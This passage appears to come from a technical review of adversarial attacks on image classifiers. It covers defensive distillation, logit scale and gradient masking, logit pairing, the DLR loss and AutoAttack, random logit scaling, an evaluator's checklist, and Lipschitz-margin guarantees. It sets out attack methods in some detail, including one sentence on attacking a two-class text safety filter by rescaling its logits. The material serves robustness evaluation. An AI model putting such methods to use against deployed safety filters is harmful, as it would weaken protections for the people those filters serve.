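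The transfer attack does not succeed against every defence. Papernot and co-authors also tested it against adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training pictures. When they trained a network on examples in which each pixel had changed by 0.3, pictures transferred from a substitute with changes of the same size fooled it only 1.31% of the time. At 0.4 the rate was 10.3%. A low transfer rate does not prove that a network is robust, since a better substitute might fool it more often, but distillation did not achieve even a low rate.

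Later attacks transferred even more easily. *EAD* (2017) penalises a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms, and its adversarial examples transferred from an undefended MNIST network to a distilled one with a success rate of nearly 99%.

### Attacks that see only the label

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) also removed the substitute. Its Boundary Attack queries the defended network directly and uses only the predicted label. Unlike most attacks, it starts far from the original picture and moves closer.

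1. Start from random noise that the network does not label as it labels the original picture. (For a targeted attack, start from a real picture of the target class.)
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original picture.
4. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

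The attack adjusts the size of the random steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side. Near an almost flat boundary, a sideways step has roughly an even chance of crossing it, so if far fewer than half stay on the wrong side, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary. The search ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

Multiplying the logits by a positive number changes no label, so the Boundary Attack accepts and rejects the same steps and, with the same random numbers, ends at the same picture. Its drawback is that it needs many queries. For ResNet-50, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per picture, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations.

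Brendel and colleagues trained distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code and attacked 1,000 pictures from each data set. They measured the median squared L2 change divided by the number of pixel values. Converted to ordinary L2 distances, the medians were 1.68 for the standard MNIST network and 1.81 for the distilled one, and 0.13 and 0.20 for the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks. The fast gradient sign method found adversarial examples for both standard networks but failed on both distilled ones.

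### The distance that distillation did add

Both the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack had to change pictures slightly more to fool distilled networks than undistilled ones. The table gives Carlini and Wagner's mean distances over the first 1,000 test pictures, with a target class drawn at random from the wrong labels.

| Data set and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 | Increase |
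|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds "almost no value" and that their L-infinity attack does about equally well on both kinds of network. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L-infinity distances. The gain is still tiny in absolute terms. The L-infinity distance rose from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about three brightness steps out of 255 to about six, and few people would notice either change in a photograph.

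The 2015 paper claimed that defensive distillation increased the number of features an attacker has to change on MNIST almost ninefold. With the stronger attack, the increase is only three pixels.

One entry in the paper's results for distilled networks is unusable and probably a misprint. When the attacker may pick the easiest wrong class for each picture, the mean L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 is listed as 0.0092 for the ordinary network and 0.002 for the distilled one. The conference version, Carlini and Wagner (2017), also has 0.002. That figure would mean that distillation made the network more than four times easier to fool, while every other distance in the comparison went up. It is also too low for valid pictures. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit picture is 1/255, or 0.0039, and only about a fifth of the pictures need no change because the network already gets them wrong.

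The source of the remaining gain is less clear. Part of the increase could come from the search working slightly less well on distilled networks. This is less likely for CIFAR-10, because the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, also found a distance about 50% larger on the distilled network. On MNIST it found an increase of only 8%. Temperature is an unlikely cause on MNIST, given the correlation of −0.05, so the soft labels, the second round of training or variation between training runs could all account for a gain of that size. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the temperature experiment on CIFAR-10, where the gain was largest.

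### The defenders' replies

Papernot and McDaniel published their test of the fast gradient sign method on 19 July 2016. They presented the attack's low success rate as support for the defence. Their report does not discuss dividing the logits by T, although Carlini and Wagner showed that same month that doing so defeats the defence.

Carlini and Wagner cite the report for the puzzling failure of the fast gradient sign method even after division by T, but the report doesn't describe any such division, and neither paper gives a success rate for the attack with this division.

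If the claim is right, distillation must do more than rescale the logits. On an exact rescaled copy of an ordinary network, the divided attack would be the same as the attack on the original, which fooled 88% of the test pictures. JSMA's failure on the logits leads to the same conclusion.

Adversarial examples for the distilled network can still be found despite this failure. The experiments with a substitute used the same one-step method, and the resulting pictures fooled distilled networks at every temperature. The distilled network's own gradient at the original picture therefore seems to point in a poor direction for finding them. A one-step attack depends entirely on that gradient, while the modified JSMA recalculates the gradient after every pixel, which may be why division by T made the JSMA work but not the one-step attack. An iterative sign attack on the divided logits would test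 this idea, but the question seems to have remained open. Brendel and colleagues later ran the fast gradient sign method, but they attribute its failure to the saturated softmax and do not report dividing the logits.

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that two kinds of attack evade the original defence. Adversarial examples made on an undefended substitute network also fool the distilled one, which they attributed to how readily such examples transfer between networks trained for the same task. Optimisation attacks in the style of Carlini and Wagner succeed too, which they attributed to gradient masking. Their revised defence keeps the temperature at T = 1 and trains the second network on labels that express the first network's uncertainty.

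To measure that uncertainty, they pass each training picture through the first network 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units each time. The uncertainty σ(x) is the variance of the logits across these passes. The second network has one extra class for outliers. Its training label for x assigns the outlier class a probability of 0.9 · σ(x)/σ_max, where σ_max is the largest uncertainty in the training set, and assigns the rest to the correct class. For instance, a picture with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its true digit. An adversarial example counts as a failure for the defender only if the network classifies it as a wrong digit.

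On MNIST, the revised network classified 97.28% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. It put fewer than 1% of them in the outlier class. The fast gradient method fooled the undefended network on 90.8% of the pictures, JSMA on 92.2%, and an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's on 96.0%. The revised network classified correctly or flagged as outliers a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples whose L2 change was below 4.

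Papernot and McDaniel also compared direct attacks with attacks transferred from other networks, both defended and undefended. If the defence masked its gradients, transferred examples would do clearly better than direct ones. The two did about equally well, which is the kind of evidence the 2015 evaluation lacked.

The optimisation attack still succeeded when the attacker aimed for a logit lead between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel reported this range themselves and described their evaluation, which covered only MNIST, as preliminary.

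## Logit scale in later defences and robustness tests

The attacks of 2016 and 2017 showed how to test a network whose logits have grown, but researchers kept proposing defences that act on the logits and testing them with the cross-entropy gradient. The reported accuracy often collapsed when a second team attacked the same kind of network. Logit scale explains some of these collapses and is unrelated to the others. Telling them apart requires checking which change to the attack lowered the accuracy.

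### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added penalties on the logits to the training loss. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between an image's logits and those of its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for two unaltered images, which often belong to different classes, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Logit squeezing penalises the norm of the logits directly.

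Multiplying a network's logits by a number between 0 and 1 lowers all three penalties without moving any decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has logits m/2 and −m/2, and training adds half their L2 norm to the cross-entropy loss. The total, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.35m, is smallest at m = 0.6, where the confidence is 65%. Squeezing therefore has the opposite effect on logit scale from distillation. It leaves the softmax far from saturated, so rounding to zero can't explain why an attack fails on a squeezed network.

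In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack. They trained the clean-pairing and squeezing networks themselves because Kannan and co-authors had not released theirs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 76.5 of 255 brightness levels on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. The default attack started once and took 40 small steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack took more and larger steps (200 on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10) and restarted from 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under attack on 1,000 test images.

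| Training method | MNIST, default attack | MNIST, strongest attack | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on half of each batch | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no protection. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures, they found many local maxima where the attack can get stuck, and for some pictures only a lucky starting point led to an adversarial example. They kept the cross-entropy loss throughout and just searched harder. These defences masked the gradients, but the scale of the logits didn't cause the masking.

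Adversarial logit pairing beat adversarial training by 0.7 points on MNIST and 3.4 on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was real robustness or another effect of the distorted loss surface.

The original claim for adversarial logit pairing was much larger. On ImageNet, with a targeted attack that could change each pixel by 16/255, Kannan and co-authors reported 27.9% accuracy, against 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network released with the code and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%, with the attack producing its target class 98.6% of the time. Raising the number of steps in the defenders' evaluation code from 20 to 100 had already reduced the accuracy considerably, and the final attack used up to 1,000 steps. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures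 may come from different networks, because Kannan and co-authors said they had measured theirs on models they had not released.

Engstrom and colleagues also found a bumpier loss surface around some images. Attacks on the network trained with logit pairing needed more steps than attacks on an ordinary network, but here too they reached roughly the same result when run for longer.

### A loss that ignores scale

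Logit scale made a PGD attack fail on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, which classifies 81.30% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on the network and found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same attack again, the test became much more accurate. An evaluator who relied on cross-entropy alone, without rescaling the logits, would have reported a robust accuracy of nearly 80%. The developers had claimed 43.17%, and the best attacks later reduced that figure to 40.22%.

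Croce and Hein wanted a loss that needs no such correction. They proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR. Let y be the correct class, and let z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ be the three largest logits in order. Then

DLR(x, y) = −[z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j] / [z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎].

The attacker tries to maximise this loss. Its numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly, zero on the decision boundary and positive when the network misclassifies it.

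Replacing every logit z with az + b, where a is positive and b is any number, leaves the ratio unchanged. The logits keep their order, b drops out of both differences, and both differences are multiplied by a, which cancels in the division. Cross-entropy also doesn't depend on b, but it does depend on a.

Take the cat picture again, with logits of 8 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | DLR | Cross-entropy in 32 bits |
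|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 1 | −0.71 | 0.0076 |
| 800, 300, 100 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 28, 23, 21 | −0.71 | 0.0076 |
| 5, 4, 1 (closer to the boundary) | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4, 5, 1 (misclassified) | 0.25 | 1.33 |

Because of the denominator, an attack can appear to make progress by lowering the logit of a class that doesn't affect the margin. If the attacker lowers the fox logit from 1 to −2 and leaves the other two alone, the DLR rises from −0.71 to −0.5, but the picture's logit margin is still 5. Croce and Hein chose this denominator because it favours pictures whose top two logits are close together and well above the third.

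For an attack with a chosen target class t, they changed the formula to

−[z_y − z_t] / [z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2].

With the old denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the target was in third place, so its gradient would be zero.

The ratio needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four. With only two logits, any loss that stays the same when the logits are shifted together or multiplied by a positive constant can depend only on which logit is larger, so it is flat everywhere except on the boundary. For a two-class network, such as a filter that labels text safe or unsafe, an evaluator can instead rescale the logits before each step so that the margin is about 1, as Yu and Xu did, and treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient.

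### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built the DLR loss into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step twice the size of the permitted change and halves it whenever progress stalls, going back to the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR, run against nine target classes.
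- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. On the network where the cross-entropy attack did worst, accuracy was 89.48% under that attack and 0% under the DLR attack. The DLR attack was within 12 percentage points of the best of the four attacks on every network. Logit scale does not explain all of the difference between the two attacks, because the DLR attack also targets nine wrong classes in turn, while the cross-entropy attack follows a mixture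 of them.

Over the 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's logit difference and 48.53% with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The gap between cross-entropy and either alternative is therefore more important than the gap between the two alternatives. On individual networks, the logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

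A scale-invariant loss does not help against other kinds of masking. One network in the comparison kept 32.34% accuracy under the DLR attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack, which was also the strongest attack on nearly all the MNIST networks. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim that it is definitive. Scionis and colleagues found high scores on this standard suite ambiguous.

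### Reweighted adversarial training

Logits can also be too small for an attack to work well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that training pictures closer to the decision boundary deserve more weight because they are easier to attack. They estimate a picture's distance from the boundary by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change its predicted label. Pictures that resist many steps get a small weight in the loss, and the weights average 1.

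In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the geometry-aware defence on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD, multiplying the logits by a constant α before the softmax. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031. The table compares the accuracy reported by each method's developers with the accuracy at α = 10.

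| Training method | Reported accuracy under attack | With logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training (milder adversarial examples) | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 43.89% |

For the first two methods, the attack was strongest at α = 1, and any larger α weakened it. For the reweighted network, it was strongest at α = 10. When each network is attacked at the α that lowers its accuracy most, the reweighted network goes from seven points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to about three points behind. Running PGD on the reweighted network for 200 smaller steps instead of 20 had barely lowered its accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have revealed the problem.

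Hitaj and colleagues say the result arises because multiplication restores a strong gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment. But that experiment divided the logits, and multiplying them makes the softmax saturate sooner. The strength of the gradient also doesn't matter, because Hitaj and colleagues' PGD attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

A more likely explanation is that α changes the direction of the gradient, which weights the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 1, the nearest rival 0.5 and the other eight classes 0. The nearest rival then gets 17% of the weight, and the other 83% goes to the eight classes that are further behind. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the rival gets 95%. Reweighting may well produce small logits, since it does little to enlarge the margins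 of pictures that resist attack, but confirming this would require measuring the logits. If the gradient explanation is right, an attack using the DLR loss or the plain logit difference would find the same weakness without a search over α.

The attack left 44% accuracy, far above the near-zero figures for clean pairing and squeezing. Geometry-aware reweighting is still a form of adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary. Its gain was therefore real, but the scale of its logits made it look larger.

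### Training temperature, ten years on

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) repeats the original mistake almost unchanged. Xuan, Yang and Li trained image classifiers on ordinary labels and without a second network, at softmax temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then attacked them at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues left out this experiment in 2015.

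The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner.

| Training temperature | Unaltered pictures | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

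The network trained at T = 100 lost less than one point of accuracy under PGD. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, which was adversarially trained on extra data, kept 59.53% accuracy at the same perturbation size.

The jump between T = 10 and T = 30 is consistent with 32-bit arithmetic, in which the gradient rounds to zero once the margin passes about 104. If an ordinary network has margins of 5 to 10 and the logits grow in proportion to the temperature, training at T = 10 gives margins of 50 to 100 and training at T = 30 gives 150 to 300. Xuan and colleagues also report that the attack barely changed the logits of their high-temperature networks, as happens when the gradient is zero and the image hardly changes.

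They interpret the results differently. They say that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, although that setting saturates a network trained at T = 100. They attribute the robustness to the geometry of the classes, arguing that the attack has no clear direction to follow because no single wrong class is much closer than the others.

They concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also set aside the DLR loss and FAB because, in their view, these aim at one wrong class and so are not truly untargeted. But a successful targeted attack changes the label, and robust accuracy counts changed labels as errors however the attacker chose the direction. A claim that excludes these attacks describes how PGD behaves on the network but does not establish how far the images are from the decision boundary.

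The Carlini-Wagner attack was run with weak settings, since at T = 1 the network still classified 19.19% of pictures correctly under it, while PGD fooled the network on every one. The 37.32% at T = 100 is only an upper bound on robustness, and a better attack could bring it much lower, so the Carlini-Wagner column also doesn't show that the temperature roughly doubled the robustness.

Xuan and colleagues also combined a high temperature with adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70. They applied the temperature only to the loss on clean images and kept the loss on adversarial images at T = 1, which should keep the logits closer to their usual size. The gain could be real, but they measured it only with PGD, so it would first need to be confirmed with an attack that uses a scale-invariant loss.

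*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for language models, reports that training text classifiers at higher temperatures generally improves accuracy under attack, with a slight reversal at T = 20 on one collection of film reviews. Many attacks on text choose which word to replace by measuring how much each change lowers the probability of the correct class. If that probability rounds to 1 and stays there, the attack cannot tell which word to replace, so this result too needs to be checked with a method that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

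### Random scaling as a defence

Logit pairing, reweighting and a high training temperature all act during training. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) instead rescales the logits of a trained network. For each picture it receives, the defence multiplies all the logits by a new random number, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 1,000, and returns the result.

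The defence targets attackers who cannot see the weights and learn from the returned scores, for example by altering a picture at random and keeping the change if the margin falls. Suppose the cat picture has true logits 8, 3 and 1, and the random multiplier is 4. The attacker sees 32, 12 and 4, a margin of 20. A small change to the picture then gives true logits of 7, 3.5 and 1, which reduces the true margin from 5 to 3.5, but the next multiplier is 9. The attacker sees 63, 31.5 and 9, and discards the change because the margin appears to have risen to 31.5.

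Dashtbani and colleagues tested five attacks of this kind on 1,000 images from each data set, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for multipliers from 0.5 to 1,000.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 73.03% | 99.34% | 56.88% |
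| Bandit | 100% | 1.56% | 99.6% | 27.54% |
| Square | 100% | 43.05% | 100% | 48.52% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.85% | 100% | 21.41% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 65.36% | 79.18% | 48.47% |

The defence does not reduce accuracy, whereas rival defences that add random noise reduced it by up to four points. But random scaling makes the confidence scores less reliable, raising the expected calibration error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.7% to about 4.5%.

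An attacker who knows about the defence can send the same picture several times and average the outputs. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 rose from about 40% with one query per step to 55% with 10 and 74% with 100. Other randomised defences did worse, with an attack success rate of about 84% at 100 queries.

The attacker may not need to average, however. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and the DLR formula cancels any multiplier, even one that changes with every query. In the example above, the attacker's first answer gives −20/28 = −0.71 and the second gives −31.5/54 = −0.58. The true logits give the same values, so the attacker can correctly tell that the picture has moved closer to the boundary. If the service returns probabilities instead, the logarithm of the ratio between two of them is the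 multiplier times the difference between the two logits, so the same division works until the probabilities start to round to 0. This argument is only algebraic, and an experiment would be needed to show how much of the protection remains.

Square Attack works equally well on a network and on a fixed rescaling of it, because it only checks whether the margin has gone up or down. The defence therefore depends on the multiplier changing with each query, but a ratio of logit differences cancels the multiplier.

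Because no label changes, every picture keeps its input-space margin, and label-only methods such as the Boundary Attack work as before. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. That is a fair argument for a service that limits or monitors queries, though the defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find and doesn't remove them.

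Their experiments on an earlier defence, AAA, illustrate the risk. AAA adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss follows a wave with false low points. When they changed Square Attack to reverse direction after ten failed attempts in a row, its success rate against AAA rose from 45.80% to 81.42%.

### A procedure for evaluators

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns many of the lessons above into automated tests that run alongside an attack. The steps below combine these tests with the checks that exposed weaknesses in this section's defences. Gradient checks come first because they need little computation and only a small random sample of images.

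1. **Count the zeros in the gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each sampled picture. Pintor and colleagues raise an alarm if its norm is exactly zero, or if the calculation fails, for even one picture. A norm test misses the partial rounding that begins at a margin of about 17 in 32 bits, so count the individual zero entries too, and record the logit margins.

2. **Rerun the attack at other scales.** Multiply the logits by constants from 0.01 to 100, as Hitaj and co-authors did, and plot the accuracy against the constant. Rescaling changes no decision, so any variation comes from the attack. Report the lowest accuracy. The range has to run in both directions, because distilled networks need smaller logits and the reweighted network needed larger ones.

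3. **Switch to a scale-invariant loss and search properly.** Use the DLR, or rescale the margin before every step if there are only two classes. Then make sure the search has finished. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if the last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. Many random restarts also help, since logit squeezing looked robust until the attack had tried thousands.

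4. **Measure the smallest change that works.** Run an attack that minimises the distance, such as FAB or the Carlini-Wagner attack, on the defended network and on an undefended one with the same architecture. Compare the typical distances in a stated norm. If a defence raises the accuracy at one fixed size of change but leaves these distances alone, it has probably disturbed the attack and left the boundary in place.

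5. **Test transfer.** Build adversarial examples on the undefended network and try them on the defended one. If they succeed more often than a direct attack, the defended network's gradients are hiding something. Pintor and colleagues warn of two faults in widely used software. PGD in the four most popular libraries returned the last picture it reached, even if an earlier one had already fooled the network. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, so in a transfer test the evaluator may send the second network an unaltered picture and count the correct answer as robustness. A label-only attack is a useful addition here.

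6. **Remove the limit on the change.** Let every pixel take any value between 0 and 1 and run the attack again. It should now succeed on every picture. One failure is enough to show that the attack is getting stuck, and the accuracy figures from the earlier steps are then too high.

A defence can pass all six of Pintor and colleagues' indicators and still be weak. They compare the indicators to software tests, which catch known faults but cannot prove that a program has none.

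## When a logit margin does measure distance

A logit margin alone gives no information about distance, because nothing limits how steeply the margin can fall between an input and the decision boundary. A known Lipschitz constant sets such a limit, so the margin can then guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary. The total size of the weights is a looser substitute for that constant. In networks trained on adversarial examples, logit margins often rank inputs by distance fairly well even without a stated limit.

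### A guaranteed radius

*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on making large pretrained models more robust, proves that a label cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the logit margin. In the cat picture, with logits 8, 3 and 1, the label would stay "cat" even if the cat logit fell and the dog logit rose by just under 2.5 each. To get a distance from this, we also need to know how much a given change in the pixels can move the logits.

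Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole logit vector to limit how fast the margin m(x) can change, which gives a guaranteed L2 radius of m(x) / (√2 L). The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, where a perturbation lowers the top logit and raises a rival by equal amounts.

If the cat network has L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 5/√2, or about 3.54. On a 28-by-28 image, that is the size of a change of 0.126 to every pixel. If L = 100, the radius is 0.035, or about 0.0013 per pixel. At L = 1, the half-margin rule would guarantee a radius of only 2.5, because it allows for both logits moving by the full amount at once.

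Rescaling the logits does not change the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, because it multiplies both by the same factor. If the architecture fixes L at 1, the logits cannot be scaled up, because that would raise L above 1.

The guaranteed radius can still depend on how a network splits a score difference between its logits. The straight-boundary classifier has the score difference 3x₁ + 4x₂, so its margin is 1 at (0.12, 0.16), which is 0.2 from the boundary. If class A's logit is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and class B's is always zero, L is 5 and the guaranteed radius is 1/(5√2), about 0.14. If the logits are instead 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ and its negative, every probability stays the same, but L falls to 3.54 and the radius is exactly 0.2. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second version of the rule that avoids this loss. It divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last,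 multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. This gives a radius of 0.2 for both pairs of logits.

### How loose the guarantee can be

Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general, so Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate an upper bound. They bound each layer separately, multiply the bounds of successive layers, and add the bounds of branches whose outputs the network sums. They tested the bound on a small convolutional network, trained once in the ordinary way and once with their own method, which enlarges the guaranteed radius.

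| Measurement | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound on L, relative to the estimated global L | 39.9 times | 1.42 times |
| Global L relative to L near the input | 1.13 times | 1.02 times |
| Smallest attack found, relative to the radius from the local L | 1.82 times | 1.15 times |
| Median guaranteed L2 radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |

The first three rows are approximate because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 82. Its guarantee was correct but almost useless, with a median of 0.012 when the DeepFool attack needed a median change of 0.97. Nearly all of the gap came from multiplying the layers' constants together.

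Lipschitz-margin training reduced the overall gap to a factor of about 1.7. The new network's median guaranteed radius, 1.02, was larger than the median size of the changes that had fooled the ordinary network.

### Making the margin target follow the steepness

To train for a chosen radius c, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 c L to every wrong class's logit before they compute the loss. The correct class then has to lead by more than √2 c L, which is the lead that guarantees a radius of c. Suppose c is 1 and the cat network has L = 100. Each wrong logit rises by 141, so cat's 8 is compared with 144 for dog and 142 for fox. Multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies L by ten, which leaves cat ten times further behind. To close the gap, the network has to become less steep relative to its margins. If c is raised far enough, the best solution becomes a constant function that gives every picture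 the same label.

On house-number photographs, a 16-layer network trained this way classified 96.38% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 98.31% for ordinary training with weight decay. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with L2 changes of up to 0.5, its accuracy was 55.11%, compared with 20.98% for the network with weight decay. The attack ran for only 100 steps without restarts, so both figures may be too high. The median proven radius was about 0.029, much smaller than the 0.5 allowed in the attack. Two other methods that limit the weights directly did no better under attack than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that batch normalisation can cancel such limits by scaling the signals back up, so the Lipschitz bound has to include those layers.

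Some recent training methods still use a margin target that ignores steepness. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds the penalty max(0, 1 − m)² to the cross-entropy loss, where m is the logit margin of the correct class. A network that classifies its training pictures correctly can remove this penalty without moving the boundary, by scaling up its logits until every margin exceeds 1. The method also penalises differences between the probabilities for a picture and for a perturbed copy. Scaling up the logits eventually removes this penalty too if the network gives both the same label, but increases it if the labels differ. Any gain in distance to the boundary would therefore have to come from copies that the network labels differently.

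### Temperature when the steepness is fixed

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) studied networks built so that L cannot exceed 1. These networks can draw any decision boundary that an unconstrained network can, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives L = 1 and leaves the boundary unchanged. To demonstrate this, Béthune and colleagues trained a constrained network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels.

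The constraint does change the effect of the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the cat network's logits by 100 gives 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, and a confidence of 35%. At T = 1, the loss for this correct answer is almost as high as for a guess, so training mainly enlarges the margins of easy pictures and does little for difficult ones. Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a constant τ in the loss, which is the same as setting the temperature to T = 1/τ. Increasing τ raises accuracy but shrinks the guaranteed radii. With a well-chosen τ, a small constrained network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

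In defensive distillation, the temperature T had little lasting effect on the boundary because the logits could grow to compensate. When L is fixed, the logits cannot grow this way, so the temperature does affect where the boundary goes. At very high T, training maximises the average guaranteed radius, counting the radius as negative for wrong answers. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a classifier can be wrong almost half the time on some pairs of classes, even though the classes do not overlap.

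With two classes, a logit margin can equal the distance to the decision boundary. If the score difference f has Lipschitz constant 1, the distance from an input x to the boundary is at least |f(x)|. The two are equal when f is the signed distance function, which is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. An attacker can then reach the boundary in a single gradient step, but this is not a weakness, because the step has length |f(x)|. Dividing the score difference in the straight-boundary example by 5 gives its signed distance function, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is 0.2 at the input.

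Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit if the cross-entropy loss approaches zero on a training set with at least two different labels. In unconstrained training on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights (the most they can stretch an input) grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while accuracy on unseen digits stayed at about 99%.

### Dividing the margin by the size of the weights

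The size of the weights is much easier to compute than the Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms (the constants added to each weighted sum), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c to the power D. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore study the normalised margin:

normalised margin = (smallest margin of any training input) / ‖θ‖ᴰ,

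where ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights together. The power of c cancels, so enlarging the weights cannot change this ratio. In the straight-boundary example there is one layer with weights 3 and 4, so a training input with a margin of 1 has a normalised margin of 1/5. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the distance of the nearest training input from the boundary.

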